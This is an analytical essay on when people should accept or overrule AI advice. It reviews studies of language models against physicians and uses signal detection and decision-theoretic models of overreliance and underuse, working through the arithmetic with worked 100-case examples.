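The first two results come from Brodeur and colleagues, whose study of OpenAI's o1 model appeared in *Science* in April 2026. They compared the model with physicians on written cases and on real patients picked at random from a Boston emergency room. The model and the physicians gave second opinions at three points: triage, the first examination by a physician, and admission. Reviewers who did not know which opinions came from the AI graded them. epocrates reports that the model's lead was greatest at triage, when there was least information. Even there, it led the better physician by nine patients, so chance might account for some of the difference. The test also used only text, without scans or anything a physician could see at the bedside. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language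 model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published title does not include the word "superhuman".

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model with the full case file supplies the answers. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, one model plays five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another that objects to expensive tests. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at a cost of about $2,400 per case, or 85.5% at about $7,200. The 21 physicians, all generalists, averaged 20% at about $3,000.

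The test conditions probably account for much of that gap. The journal selects hard, instructive cases, and the physicians could not search the internet, consult textbooks or ask a specialist. Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients were healthy. The test therefore can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, which would matter a great deal in an ordinary clinic.

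Newer models also beat physicians on more ordinary cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems on invented consultations in Polish. All five systems scored higher than the physicians, from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 82% for Doctorina, a medical product whose maker employs most of the researchers. Physicians who reviewed the treatment plans rated 26.3% of the human ones poor or very poor, compared with 5.3% of Claude Opus 5's.

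### When overruling the AI helps

Even if AI is better on average, a physician could still improve care by catching its errors. A physician who overrules the AI rescues a case by replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and spoils a case by doing the reverse. The result is:

Joint score = AI's score alone + cases rescued − cases spoiled

In the 100-case example, the AI scores 85 alone. The person corrects 4 of its mistakes but underuses it in 14 other cases by overriding a correct answer, which brings the joint score down to 75. The essay's argument against the physician therefore rests on underuse, because a person who overrelies on the AI and accepts its mistake does no worse than the AI would have done alone.

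With harm included, overruling is worthwhile only if:

Cases rescued × harm avoided per rescue > cases spoiled × harm caused per spoiled case

With 4 rescues and 14 spoiled cases, overruling the AI reduces harm overall only if the average rescue avoids more than 3.5 times as much harm as the average spoiled case causes. That could happen if the person caught four missed heart attacks and ordered 14 unnecessary blood tests. The essay's evidence is mostly about how often answers are right, so it doesn't settle whether overruling reduces harm.

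The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to rescue and more right answers to spoil. If every mistake does equal harm, overruling helps only if:

Share of errors rescued ÷ share of right answers spoiled > AI accuracy ÷ (1 − AI accuracy)

A person reviewing an AI that is right 85% of the time improves on its accuracy only if the share of its errors they correct is more than 5.7 times the share of its right answers they spoil. In the example, the person corrects 27% of the AI's errors and spoils 16% of its right answers, a ratio of only 1.6. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19. Emanuel made the same point to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Such an AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, so a physician who catches it but spoils two right answers has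 made care worse.

This reasoning assumes that physicians will keep overruling the AI too readily as it improves. If they learned to overrule it only on overwhelming evidence, their overrides might do almost no harm. The proposal gives algorithm aversion as a reason to doubt that they would learn this. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found that people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

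The 75% is a share of studies, however, so it doesn't measure how strong the aversion is or how often it leads to a wrong decision. Physicians' behaviour also varies a lot. A third of the Danish physicians ignored an AI prediction almost entirely, while those in Qazi's trial often followed advice with planted errors. And a physician who overrules an AI may have a good reason, such as something the patient mentioned that isn't in the record.

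### Cases the AI handles badly

An average can also hide a group of cases in which overruling helps. In the 100-case example, the AI does much worse on the 20 rare cases than on the 80 common ones. Suppose the person rescues about a quarter of the AI's errors in both groups, and the rescued and spoiled cases fall as follows:

| | Common | Rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
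| AI right alone | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Rescued | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Spoiled | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Right after overruling | 64 | 11 | 75 |

The person lowers the score overall but helps with the rare cases. Banning all overruling would raise the score from 75 to 85, while allowing it only for rare cases would raise it to 87. So a finding that physicians make an AI worse on average doesn't show that they should never overrule it. Limiting overruling to rare cases does require someone to identify those cases, and how to do that is a separate problem.

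The evidence conflicts on whether physicians are better where the AI fails. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI make systematically different errors, and that groups of several people and several AIs were the most reliable. This suggests that physicians have something to contribute, although a group decision is different from one physician having the last word.

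Nkansah and colleagues found less room for physicians to correct AI errors. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, so did every physician who saw the case. Doctorina missed 27 diagnoses, but for 19 of them, at least one of the other four models was right. A second AI might therefore catch many errors, though someone or something would still have to decide which AI to believe. Doctorina's accuracy was 84% on the simplest cases and 80% on the most complex, which were not the cases it handled worst. Between the same two groups, the physicians' accuracy fell from 64% to 37%.

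Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that physicians equalled or outperformed AI in a few studies since 2024, including on an intermittent form of atrial fibrillation and on patients with unusual features, and that models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test in which 31 language models gave advice on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Models' scores on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted how safe their advice was, which is another reason not to judge an autonomous system by its average accuracy.

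### Simulated cases and real patients

The most common objection to the essay is that most of its evidence comes from simulations. Southwick reports that this is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI may outperform doctors unproven. A comment under Prasad's article adds that in a written case, an expert has already gathered and checked the facts and removed contradictions, so a physician who reviews the AI's answer has no false information to correct. If much of a physician's value lies in noticing errors in the record, these tests leave out many of the mistakes that physicians would catch in a clinic.

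For example, a record might list a blood thinner that the patient stopped taking last year. A physician who asks about it can correct the record before choosing a treatment. But an AI that talks to the patient could ask the same question, so the objection is strongest against systems that only read records.

Robert Wachter, a physician who expects the best care to come from doctors using AI, cited an Oxford study in which an AI did much worse when laypeople described cases to it than when it received the written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms rather than describing their own, as patients would. One typed "bad headache" when the case described the worst headache of the patient's life. The criticism is fair, but it only partly answers Wachter's concern that patients often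 don't know which of their symptoms matter.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. Physicians judged how well AMIE and human doctors drew out patients' complaints in 159 simulated consultations, with actors playing the patients. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time and the doctors 50%. The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, which may have held them back.

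The most relevant study the essay cites, by Zeltzer and colleagues, covers 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendation, and made the final decision. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is much better evidence for the essay than another set of written cases, because the AI gathered the facts itself. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and better recommendations might not have helped patients recover faster.

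AI may also be getting better at working from messy records. Nkansah and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation on real patient data where general-purpose models did worse than physicians, and worse still when they had to collect information step by step. In a 2026 study by Ferber and colleagues, AI agents searched emergency patients' records and reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. The study was partly simulated, because a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from their discharge summaries.

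### Better decisions and better health

Ranji, the physician who wrote about the diagnosis trial, points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that efforts to improve hospitals have repeatedly shown that doing better on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, doesn't always make patients healthier. Most studies in the essay measure processes. Ranji gives the example of the Kenyan trial, where AI Consult improved records but didn't clearly improve patients' health.

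That trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested clinicians using AI rather than AI alone. But evidence on patients' health is lacking in other studies too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients. The arguments for keeping physicians in charge and for removing them are therefore equally untested.

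One of the cited trials comes closer to what Ranji asks for. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. But insulin dosing is a narrow task, and regular blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was wrong, whereas a missed cancer may not become apparent for years.

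The American Medical Association objects to the proposal on broader grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that physicians have to stay in the loop and that practising medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. He also doubts that people with chest pain want a language model to treat them. These are reasons for patients to have a physician, but they don't show that the physician should be free to overrule a more accurate diagnosis. A physician could explain the AI's diagnosis, examine the patient and discuss what the patient wants without changing the diagnosis.

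Treatment is harder to separate in this way. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who had read the physicians' conversations with GPT-4 in the diagnosis trial, accept that AI increasingly equals or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) that a human must remain accountable for weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting the risks of treatment. Physicians can hardly be held accountable for decisions they have no power to change. That power would also let them make good decisions worse, so keeping them accountable may reduce accuracy somewhat.

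Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that physicians' mistakes also harm patients, and cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing with real patients, and told Southwick that unsettled regulation, liability and payment are holding it back.

### Physicians who lose practice

The authors also expect physicians to become worse at checking AI. Medical Economics reports that deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, has already appeared among endoscopists who work with AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software points out possible growths in the bowel. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more hopeful, noting that endoscopists find more precancerous growths with AI's help.

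Both findings can be true, because an endoscopist might find more growths while using the software but, when working without it, find fewer than they did before it was introduced. Performance without the software matters more for the essay's argument, because a physician who can no longer do a task unaided will correct fewer of the AI's errors. However, spotting growths on a screen is a specialised visual skill, so the colonoscopy evidence doesn't show that physicians would as easily lose the ability to diagnose or plan treatment.

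Deskilling is also a problem for the proposal. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors would have to keep practising the tasks that AI would take over under the proposal.

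## Whether overreliance and underuse are one failure or two

The BCG consultants seem to have relied on GPT-4 too much, and the physicians in the first diagnosis trial too little. People make both errors when they can't tell right advice from wrong, and their general readiness to accept advice affects which error they make more often. Some underuse also happens before anyone has seen any advice, so it needs its own explanation. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating the errors simply as one failure of calibration, in which people misjudge how reliable AI is, or as two failures with entirely separate causes.

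### The cases side by side

In this table, tasks inside the competence boundary are those the AI did well.

| People and task | Side of the boundary | Main error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, shoe project | Inside | Little sign of either | Consultants without GPT-4 |
| Consultants, business case | Outside | Overreliance | Consultants without GPT-4 |
| Physicians, first diagnosis trial | Mostly inside | Some underuse | Physicians without GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone |
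| Physicians in Pakistan, planted errors | Wrong advice in half the cases | Overreliance, of uncertain size | Physicians with unaltered advice |
| Danish physicians, invented patients | Unknown, as the patients had no true diagnosis | Too little weight on the AI, and double-counting | Physicians shown a urine test result |
| Physicians, second diagnosis trial | Mostly inside | Neither clearly | Answers without AI, and GPT-4 alone |
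| British GPs, AI stethoscope | Uncertain | Leaving the device unused | Practices without the device |
| Kenyan clinical officers, red alerts | Mostly inside | Underuse | Experts' ratings of the advice |
| Physicians overruling AI, 2026 proposal | Inside, by assumption | Underuse | AI alone |

Overreliance appears where the advice was wrong and underuse where it was mostly right. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody can underuse an AI that is always wrong or overrely on one that is always right. Someone who accepted half of all advice that contradicted them, whatever its quality, would look gullible in the consultants' business case and stubborn in the first diagnosis trial. The table therefore can't show that consultants are more trusting than physicians. Researchers would need to measure both errors in the same people to show that, and few of these studies did.

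### How much of the gap physicians closed

The two diagnosis trials used the same vignettes and scoring, so we can compare how much of the gap between physicians' unaided score and GPT-4's own score closed when physicians had its help. In the first trial, GPT-4 led unaided physicians by an adjusted 16 points, and physicians with its help gained 2 points, an eighth of the gap. In the second, answers without AI averaged 75% and GPT-4 averaged 87%. Physicians who gave their own judgment before seeing GPT-4's analysis reached 82%, closing 58% of the gap. Those who saw the analysis first reached 85%, closing 83% of it.

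These shares are not directly comparable. The first trial's gain was so uncertain that physicians might have closed half the gap or fallen further behind, and GPT-4's score in that trial came from a prompt the physicians didn't have.

Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether physicians had become better at judging advice, because a physician who copied all of GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, would close the whole gap.

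### A model of accepting advice

Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate the ability to judge advice from the readiness to accept it. Suppose a person and an AI disagree and one of them is right. How convincing the person finds the AI's advice depends on its reasons, its tone and how well it fits what they know. Right advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. The person accepts any advice convincing enough to pass their acceptance threshold.

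To put numbers on this, assume that each kind of advice follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread. The average for right advice is d standard deviations above the average for wrong advice, and the person's threshold is t standard deviations above the average for wrong advice. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, then:

Overreliance = 1 − Φ(t)

Underuse = Φ(t − d)

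| Distance between averages (d) | Threshold (t) | Overreliance | Underuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lax (0) | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | Middle (0.5) | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | Strict (1) | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | Middle (1) | 16% | 16% |

When the averages are one standard deviation apart, telling people to trust the AI more or less only moves them between the first three rows, so one error falls and the other rises. Both errors can fall at once only if the averages move further apart, meaning that people get better at discrimination. At two standard deviations, a middle threshold produces roughly half as much of each error as it does at one.

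*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory and uses "response bias" to mean a person's general tendency to accept or reject advice. It finds that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that a laxer threshold for accepting advice is best when the AI is better. In the 100-case example, only the AI is right in 22 cases and only the person in 7. With the averages one standard deviation apart, a middle threshold gives a score of 83, below the 85 from accepting everything. The best threshold gives just under 86 but means following about 74% of the harmful advice. A high rate of overreliance can therefore result from a sensible policy when a person can't judge the advice well.

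The hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that one error rate can be misleading. Participants who saw no explanations seemed to distrust the AI, but they accepted about 30% of the helpful advice and 28% of the harmful advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Persuading them to accept more advice would have increased overreliance about as fast as it reduced underuse. The dermatology physicians who used CORA distinguished helpful from harmful advice better, with about 36% underuse and 35% overreliance. In the model, these rates put the averages for helpful and harmful advice about 0.7 standard deviations apart.

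A tool's design can also move the threshold without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that two systems can lead to similar accuracy but different patterns of error, because they change how much evidence people require. Expertise did not protect people from this effect.

The model simplifies by reducing everything that makes advice persuasive to one number, and it covers only advice that a person has seen and disagreed with.

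### Testing the calibration explanation

Overreliance can occur without miscalibration, though it is natural to treat overreliance and underuse as one failure of calibration because Lee and See link overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a user knows this and accepts all of its advice. The user's belief matches the AI's reliability, yet they follow all ten errors. If they would have answered six of those ten cases correctly alone, they have overrelied six times despite being calibrated on average.

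Accepting advice at random, at a rate that matches the AI's accuracy, would give the user fewer right answers than accepting all of it. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a user who accepts a random 90% of its advice would expect 82 right answers instead of 90, with 81 coming from accepting good advice and one from rejecting bad advice.

A defender of the calibration explanation could reply that people should be calibrated about each kind of case, not just the average. This would help, as the common and rare cases in the 100-case example showed. But telling the cases apart is a form of discrimination, which calibration in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee. For example, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

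Beliefs about average accuracy still matter because they affect the threshold for accepting advice. Someone who thinks an AI is right 60% of the time when it is really right 90% of the time will demand more convincing advice than they should. Correcting the belief would reduce their underuse but probably increase their overreliance somewhat.

But not every error comes from such a belief. Doubts about the AI's accuracy can't explain why the Danish physicians counted a dipstick result twice.

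### How often people accept advice, and which advice they accept

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure the two problems separately. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They then compare the person's actual score with two ideal scores:

- the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two answers with the same information
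- the best score that this decision-maker could reach if they had to choose the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The reliance loss is the difference between the two ideal scores, and it comes from accepting too much or too little advice. The discrimination loss is the difference between the second ideal score and the actual score, and it comes from accepting the wrong pieces of advice.

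In the 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree in 29 cases where one of them is right. If the information is good enough to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in 22 of them and scores 92. The person accepted only 11. The best possible score with 11 acceptances is 81, and the person scored 75. The reliance loss is therefore 11 points and the discrimination loss is 6. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that the person and AI could gain over the better of the two alone, which here is 7 points.)

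Another person might accept the AI's answer in exactly 22 disagreements, but take 16 of the 22 helpful answers and 6 of the 7 harmful ones. They would score 80. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this person relies on the AI neither too much nor too little, and all 12 lost points come from poor discrimination. Counting outcomes instead gives six cases of overreliance and six of underuse.

Guo and colleagues object to grading reliance by outcomes partly because counting outcomes can make underuse look like overreliance. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to be using it too little. Yet researchers who count individual errors in such experiments have found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people relied on the AI too much. Outcome counts also treat every error alike. If the AI has a 51% chance of being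 right and the person 49%, choosing the wrong one is little more than bad luck. Rejecting an AI that has a 95% chance of being right is a much worse decision, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

These objections are sound, but the alternative is harder to apply. To calculate the ideal scores, researchers must estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given what was known at the time. When almost every case in an experiment was different, Guo and colleagues could only approximate these probabilities. In a clinic, where even the right diagnosis may be unknown, outcome counts are often the best evidence available.

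A reanalysis of three earlier experiments included one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. Participants did accept too much advice, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong pieces of advice, so making participants more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem.

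In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Judging first may therefore help people accept a more suitable amount of advice without helping them recognise which advice is good. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, a measure aimed at one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

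Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, similarly distinguish the quantity of reliance from its quality. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person follows it on seven. If those are the seven right ones, the person scores 100%. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and rejects three right ones, the score is 40%. Someone who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones would average 58% by following seven, and can't expect to beat the AI's 70% however many they follow.

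Quantity also sets a limit. On yes-or-no decisions, a person can beat the AI only if:

Share of recommendations followed > 2 × AI accuracy − 100%

To beat an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person must follow more than 40% of its recommendations. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they must follow more than 80%, so even an excellent judge of advice can't beat it while overriding a quarter of its recommendations. As AI gets better, a once reasonable threshold for accepting its advice can become too strict.

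Schoeffer and colleagues also show why a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people have become better judges. Suppose people follow half of the 70%-accurate AI's recommendations at random and score 50%. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90% and override only correct ones. Both groups score 60%, although the first judges the recommendations as well as possible and the second as badly as possible.

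### Teams that made few errors of either kind

People can sometimes keep both overreliance and underuse low. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking the better of the two AIs on every question would have given 77.6%, so the teams and AIs did better together than either would have alone.

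When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, the team kept its own answer only 3.9% of the time. When a team was right, it switched to a wrong answer 1.7% of the time. These rates understate how hard the task was. In 820 of the 998 cases where a team could have underused an AI, the players were unsure of their first answer or had none. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right at first, at least one AI agreed with it.

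The harder test came when a confident team faced two AIs that both disagreed with its answer. Teams then kept a wrong answer in 8.3% of 157 cases and abandoned a right one in 8.9% of 56. These rates are still low, and in the signal detection model they put right and wrong advice about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Telling right advice from wrong is probably easier in trivia than in medicine. A player who can't recall a name may recognise it at once and see that it fits the clues, but a physician often can't confirm an unfamiliar diagnosis so quickly.

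Teams did much worse when an AI supported their mistake. When one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, they kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. Those 31 cases account for about half of the underuse. These teams sided with one AI against another, so it would be odd to say that they trusted AI too little. They gave too much weight to agreement, as a physician might when GPT-4 repeats a diagnosis it has just read.

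Strong teams tended to underuse the AIs and weak teams to overrely on them, while teams of middling skill had the best balance. On questions that anyone could interrupt to answer, teams could mute an AI to stop it from answering. Compared with the best timing in hindsight, 73% of muting decisions came too late and 18% too early, by nearly ten questions on average. The same players could therefore wait too long to mute a bad AI and mute another too soon.

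Gor and colleagues' data also suggest why right and wrong advice overlap. The researchers examined 57 features of the AIs' explanations. Ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question were among the best predictors of whether the AI was right. Players' choices instead tracked features such as quotation marks and similarity to the question's wording. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and players' choices. When the AIs disagreed, using their confidence scores to choose between them was little better than chance.

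An AI can make it easier for people to tell when to rely on it by being less confident when it is wrong. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate AI that does this well can help people more than a more accurate one that doesn't. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and one AI is right in 80 of 100 cases but always sounds equally sure. The person does best by always following it, which gives 80 right answers. A second AI is right in only 75 cases, but it sounds sure in 80 cases and is right in 72 of those. If the person follows it in those 80 cases and uses their own judgement in the other 20, getting 14 of them right, they get 86 right in total.

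Discrimination also seemed to improve with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75% over the rounds. Some of this rise may be due to selection, because the later rounds were playoffs that only the more successful teams reached.

### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction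 alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

| What people saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right, in points | Change when it was wrong, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The model predicts this pattern if an explanation makes both right and wrong advice more convincing, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The written explanations gave the best average result only because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

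The losses are larger than the gains, but this doesn't show that people accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice. Laypeople were right about 70% of the time without AI. If they did equally well on the images the AI got right and the images it got wrong, their accuracy could fall by up to 70 points when the AI was wrong but rise by only 30 when it was right.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. The AI helped them when it was right, and its errors had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the physicians resilient to those errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use its explanation to form an opinion.

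The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they had to identify diseases from a photograph alone. The AI's errors could therefore turn few right answers into wrong ones. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another because of the AI would count as resilient.

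The physicians' results also suggest underuse. The AI was right on about 79% of their cases, but with its help they put the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time. They had the right diagnosis in their top three about 60% of the time, so they often listed a correct suggestion but ranked their own diagnosis above it. Their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may have come partly from a high bar for accepting its advice, which also led them to reject good advice.

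Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI did. But someone who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong would also fit this definition. The most deferential people were also the least accurate without AI, which is hard to interpret. Less skilled people may well be worse at judging advice, but they would be more likely to be labeled deferential even if they weren't.

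### Right suggestions that users lost

The Oxford study that Wachter cited against the 2026 proposal is another example of both errors. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Adam Mahdi and colleagues gave almost 1,300 volunteers written medical scenarios and asked what the problem was and what to do about it. Some volunteers used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any other source they liked, usually a search engine. Blackburn (2025) reports in *Bot-ched advice* that the chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but volunteers who used the chatbots did so in only 34.5%.

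According to Blackburn, the transcripts show that chatbots often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but the user no longer considered it a real possibility by the end of the conversation. This is underuse, though not necessarily distrust. Bean told Blackburn that the chatbots mixed good and poor recommendations, which made it hard to identify the best course. A user who reads five suggestions and remembers the wrong two may already trust the chatbot completely, so asking them to trust it more would not help them choose among its suggestions.

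The volunteers with chatbots also did worse than those without. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the comparison group identified the problem more than 40% of the time. If the chatbot users had only ignored good advice, they should have done about as well as that group. The shortfall suggests that some followed bad advice, or spent time on a chatbot that they could have spent on a better search.

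Many users never received the right advice. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give information a little at a time instead of telling the whole story. Two volunteers described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One said they had suddenly developed the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate help. The other mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

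The signal detection model doesn't cover the second volunteer's problem, because the chatbot gave no right advice to accept. The same is true of the physicians who typed short questions into GPT-4 and the British GPs who didn't use the AI stethoscope. Judging advice better would not have helped any of them get the right answer from the AI. The volunteer needed to mention how suddenly the headache began, or needed a chatbot that asked about it.

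## What appropriate reliance would require

When a person and an AI disagree, the person should follow the AI if, given everything known about the case, it is more likely to be right. The person should also allow for the harm each mistake would do and the time and effort checking would take. People in most of the experiments didn't have the information needed to apply this rule.

### The decision rule

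If one mistake would do more harm than the other, the person should follow the AI when:

Chance the AI is wrong × harm of wrongly following it < chance one's own answer is wrong × harm of wrongly keeping it

Suppose a physician thinks a patient's chest pain is a muscle strain, but an AI suggests a heart attack. The physician gives the AI a 10% chance of being right. Treating a strain as a heart attack would do 1 unit of harm, and sending a patient with a heart attack home would do 20. Following the AI has an expected harm of 0.9 (90% of 1) and ignoring it has an expected harm of 2 (10% of 20), so the physician should follow the advice even though it is probably wrong. But if a blood test would show whether the patient is having a heart attack and do only 0.2 units of harm, testing first is better than either.

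This rule judges a decision by what the person could have known, not by how it turned out. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research summary by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, calls this a strategy-graded approach, a term from Fok and Weld.

To apply the rule, a person has to estimate the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question where the person and the AI make errors independently, Bayes' rule gives the answer when they disagree:

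Odds that the AI is right = [AI accuracy ÷ (1 − AI accuracy)] × [(1 − own accuracy) ÷ own accuracy]

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and a person 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 in the AI's favor, so the AI has a 71% chance of being right.

To use this formula well, a person needs five things. They need to know how accurate the AI is on the kind of case at hand, which requires testing it on different kinds of cases. A cue that predicts errors in individual cases would make that figure more precise. They also need to know their own accuracy. They need to know what evidence the AI has already used, because two opinions based on the same evidence are unlikely to have independent errors. Finally, they need feedback on who was right, or they can't learn any of this from experience.

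### A tested map of where the AI works

An AI's accuracy can vary widely between steps of the same job. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports a test of language models on successive stages of a case. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at listing the diseases a patient might have (differential diagnosis), but less than 40% of the time at naming the final diagnosis. A physician who had seen only the final diagnoses would have expected much better lists than the models produced.

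Even so, knowing where an AI is accurate isn't enough without knowing how accurate people are in the same situations. In the Boston emergency room study, OpenAI's o1 model had its largest lead over physicians at triage, when there was least information. An AI can be at its weakest early in a case and still be more accurate than physicians, because they also do badly with little information.

The best AI may also depend on the task. In the Polish consultations from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Doctorina scored highest on diagnosis, while Claude Opus 5 narrowly led on management.

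Accuracy can also vary between patient groups, which makes the map harder to draw. One of the biased models in Jabbour's experiment overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, a fault that would hardly affect average accuracy in a clinic with few such patients. Finding it requires testing that group separately. Estimating an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 200 cases with known answers, so a map of ten tasks and five patient groups would need about 10,000. That is feasible for a developer or a large health service but not for a single practice.

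Even telling people only the AI's average accuracy may help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's accuracy lost less from accepting the wrong pieces of advice than people who saw heatmaps of its reasoning. But the AI was so much better at the task than the participants that they could have done nearly as well as possible by almost always following it. Average accuracy is less useful when the person is sometimes the better judge.

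### A cue for the individual case

A map gives the average for a kind of case, but an AI's confidence can sometimes show which answers within that kind are doubtful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI at Google DeepMind to check whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

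The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while the majority verdict of human raters was right on 71.3%. So the confidence score identified a set of sentences that the raters collectively judged better than the AI did.

People did not use the confidence score well themselves. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. The AI's confidence was low on all of these sentences, which should have warned the raters.

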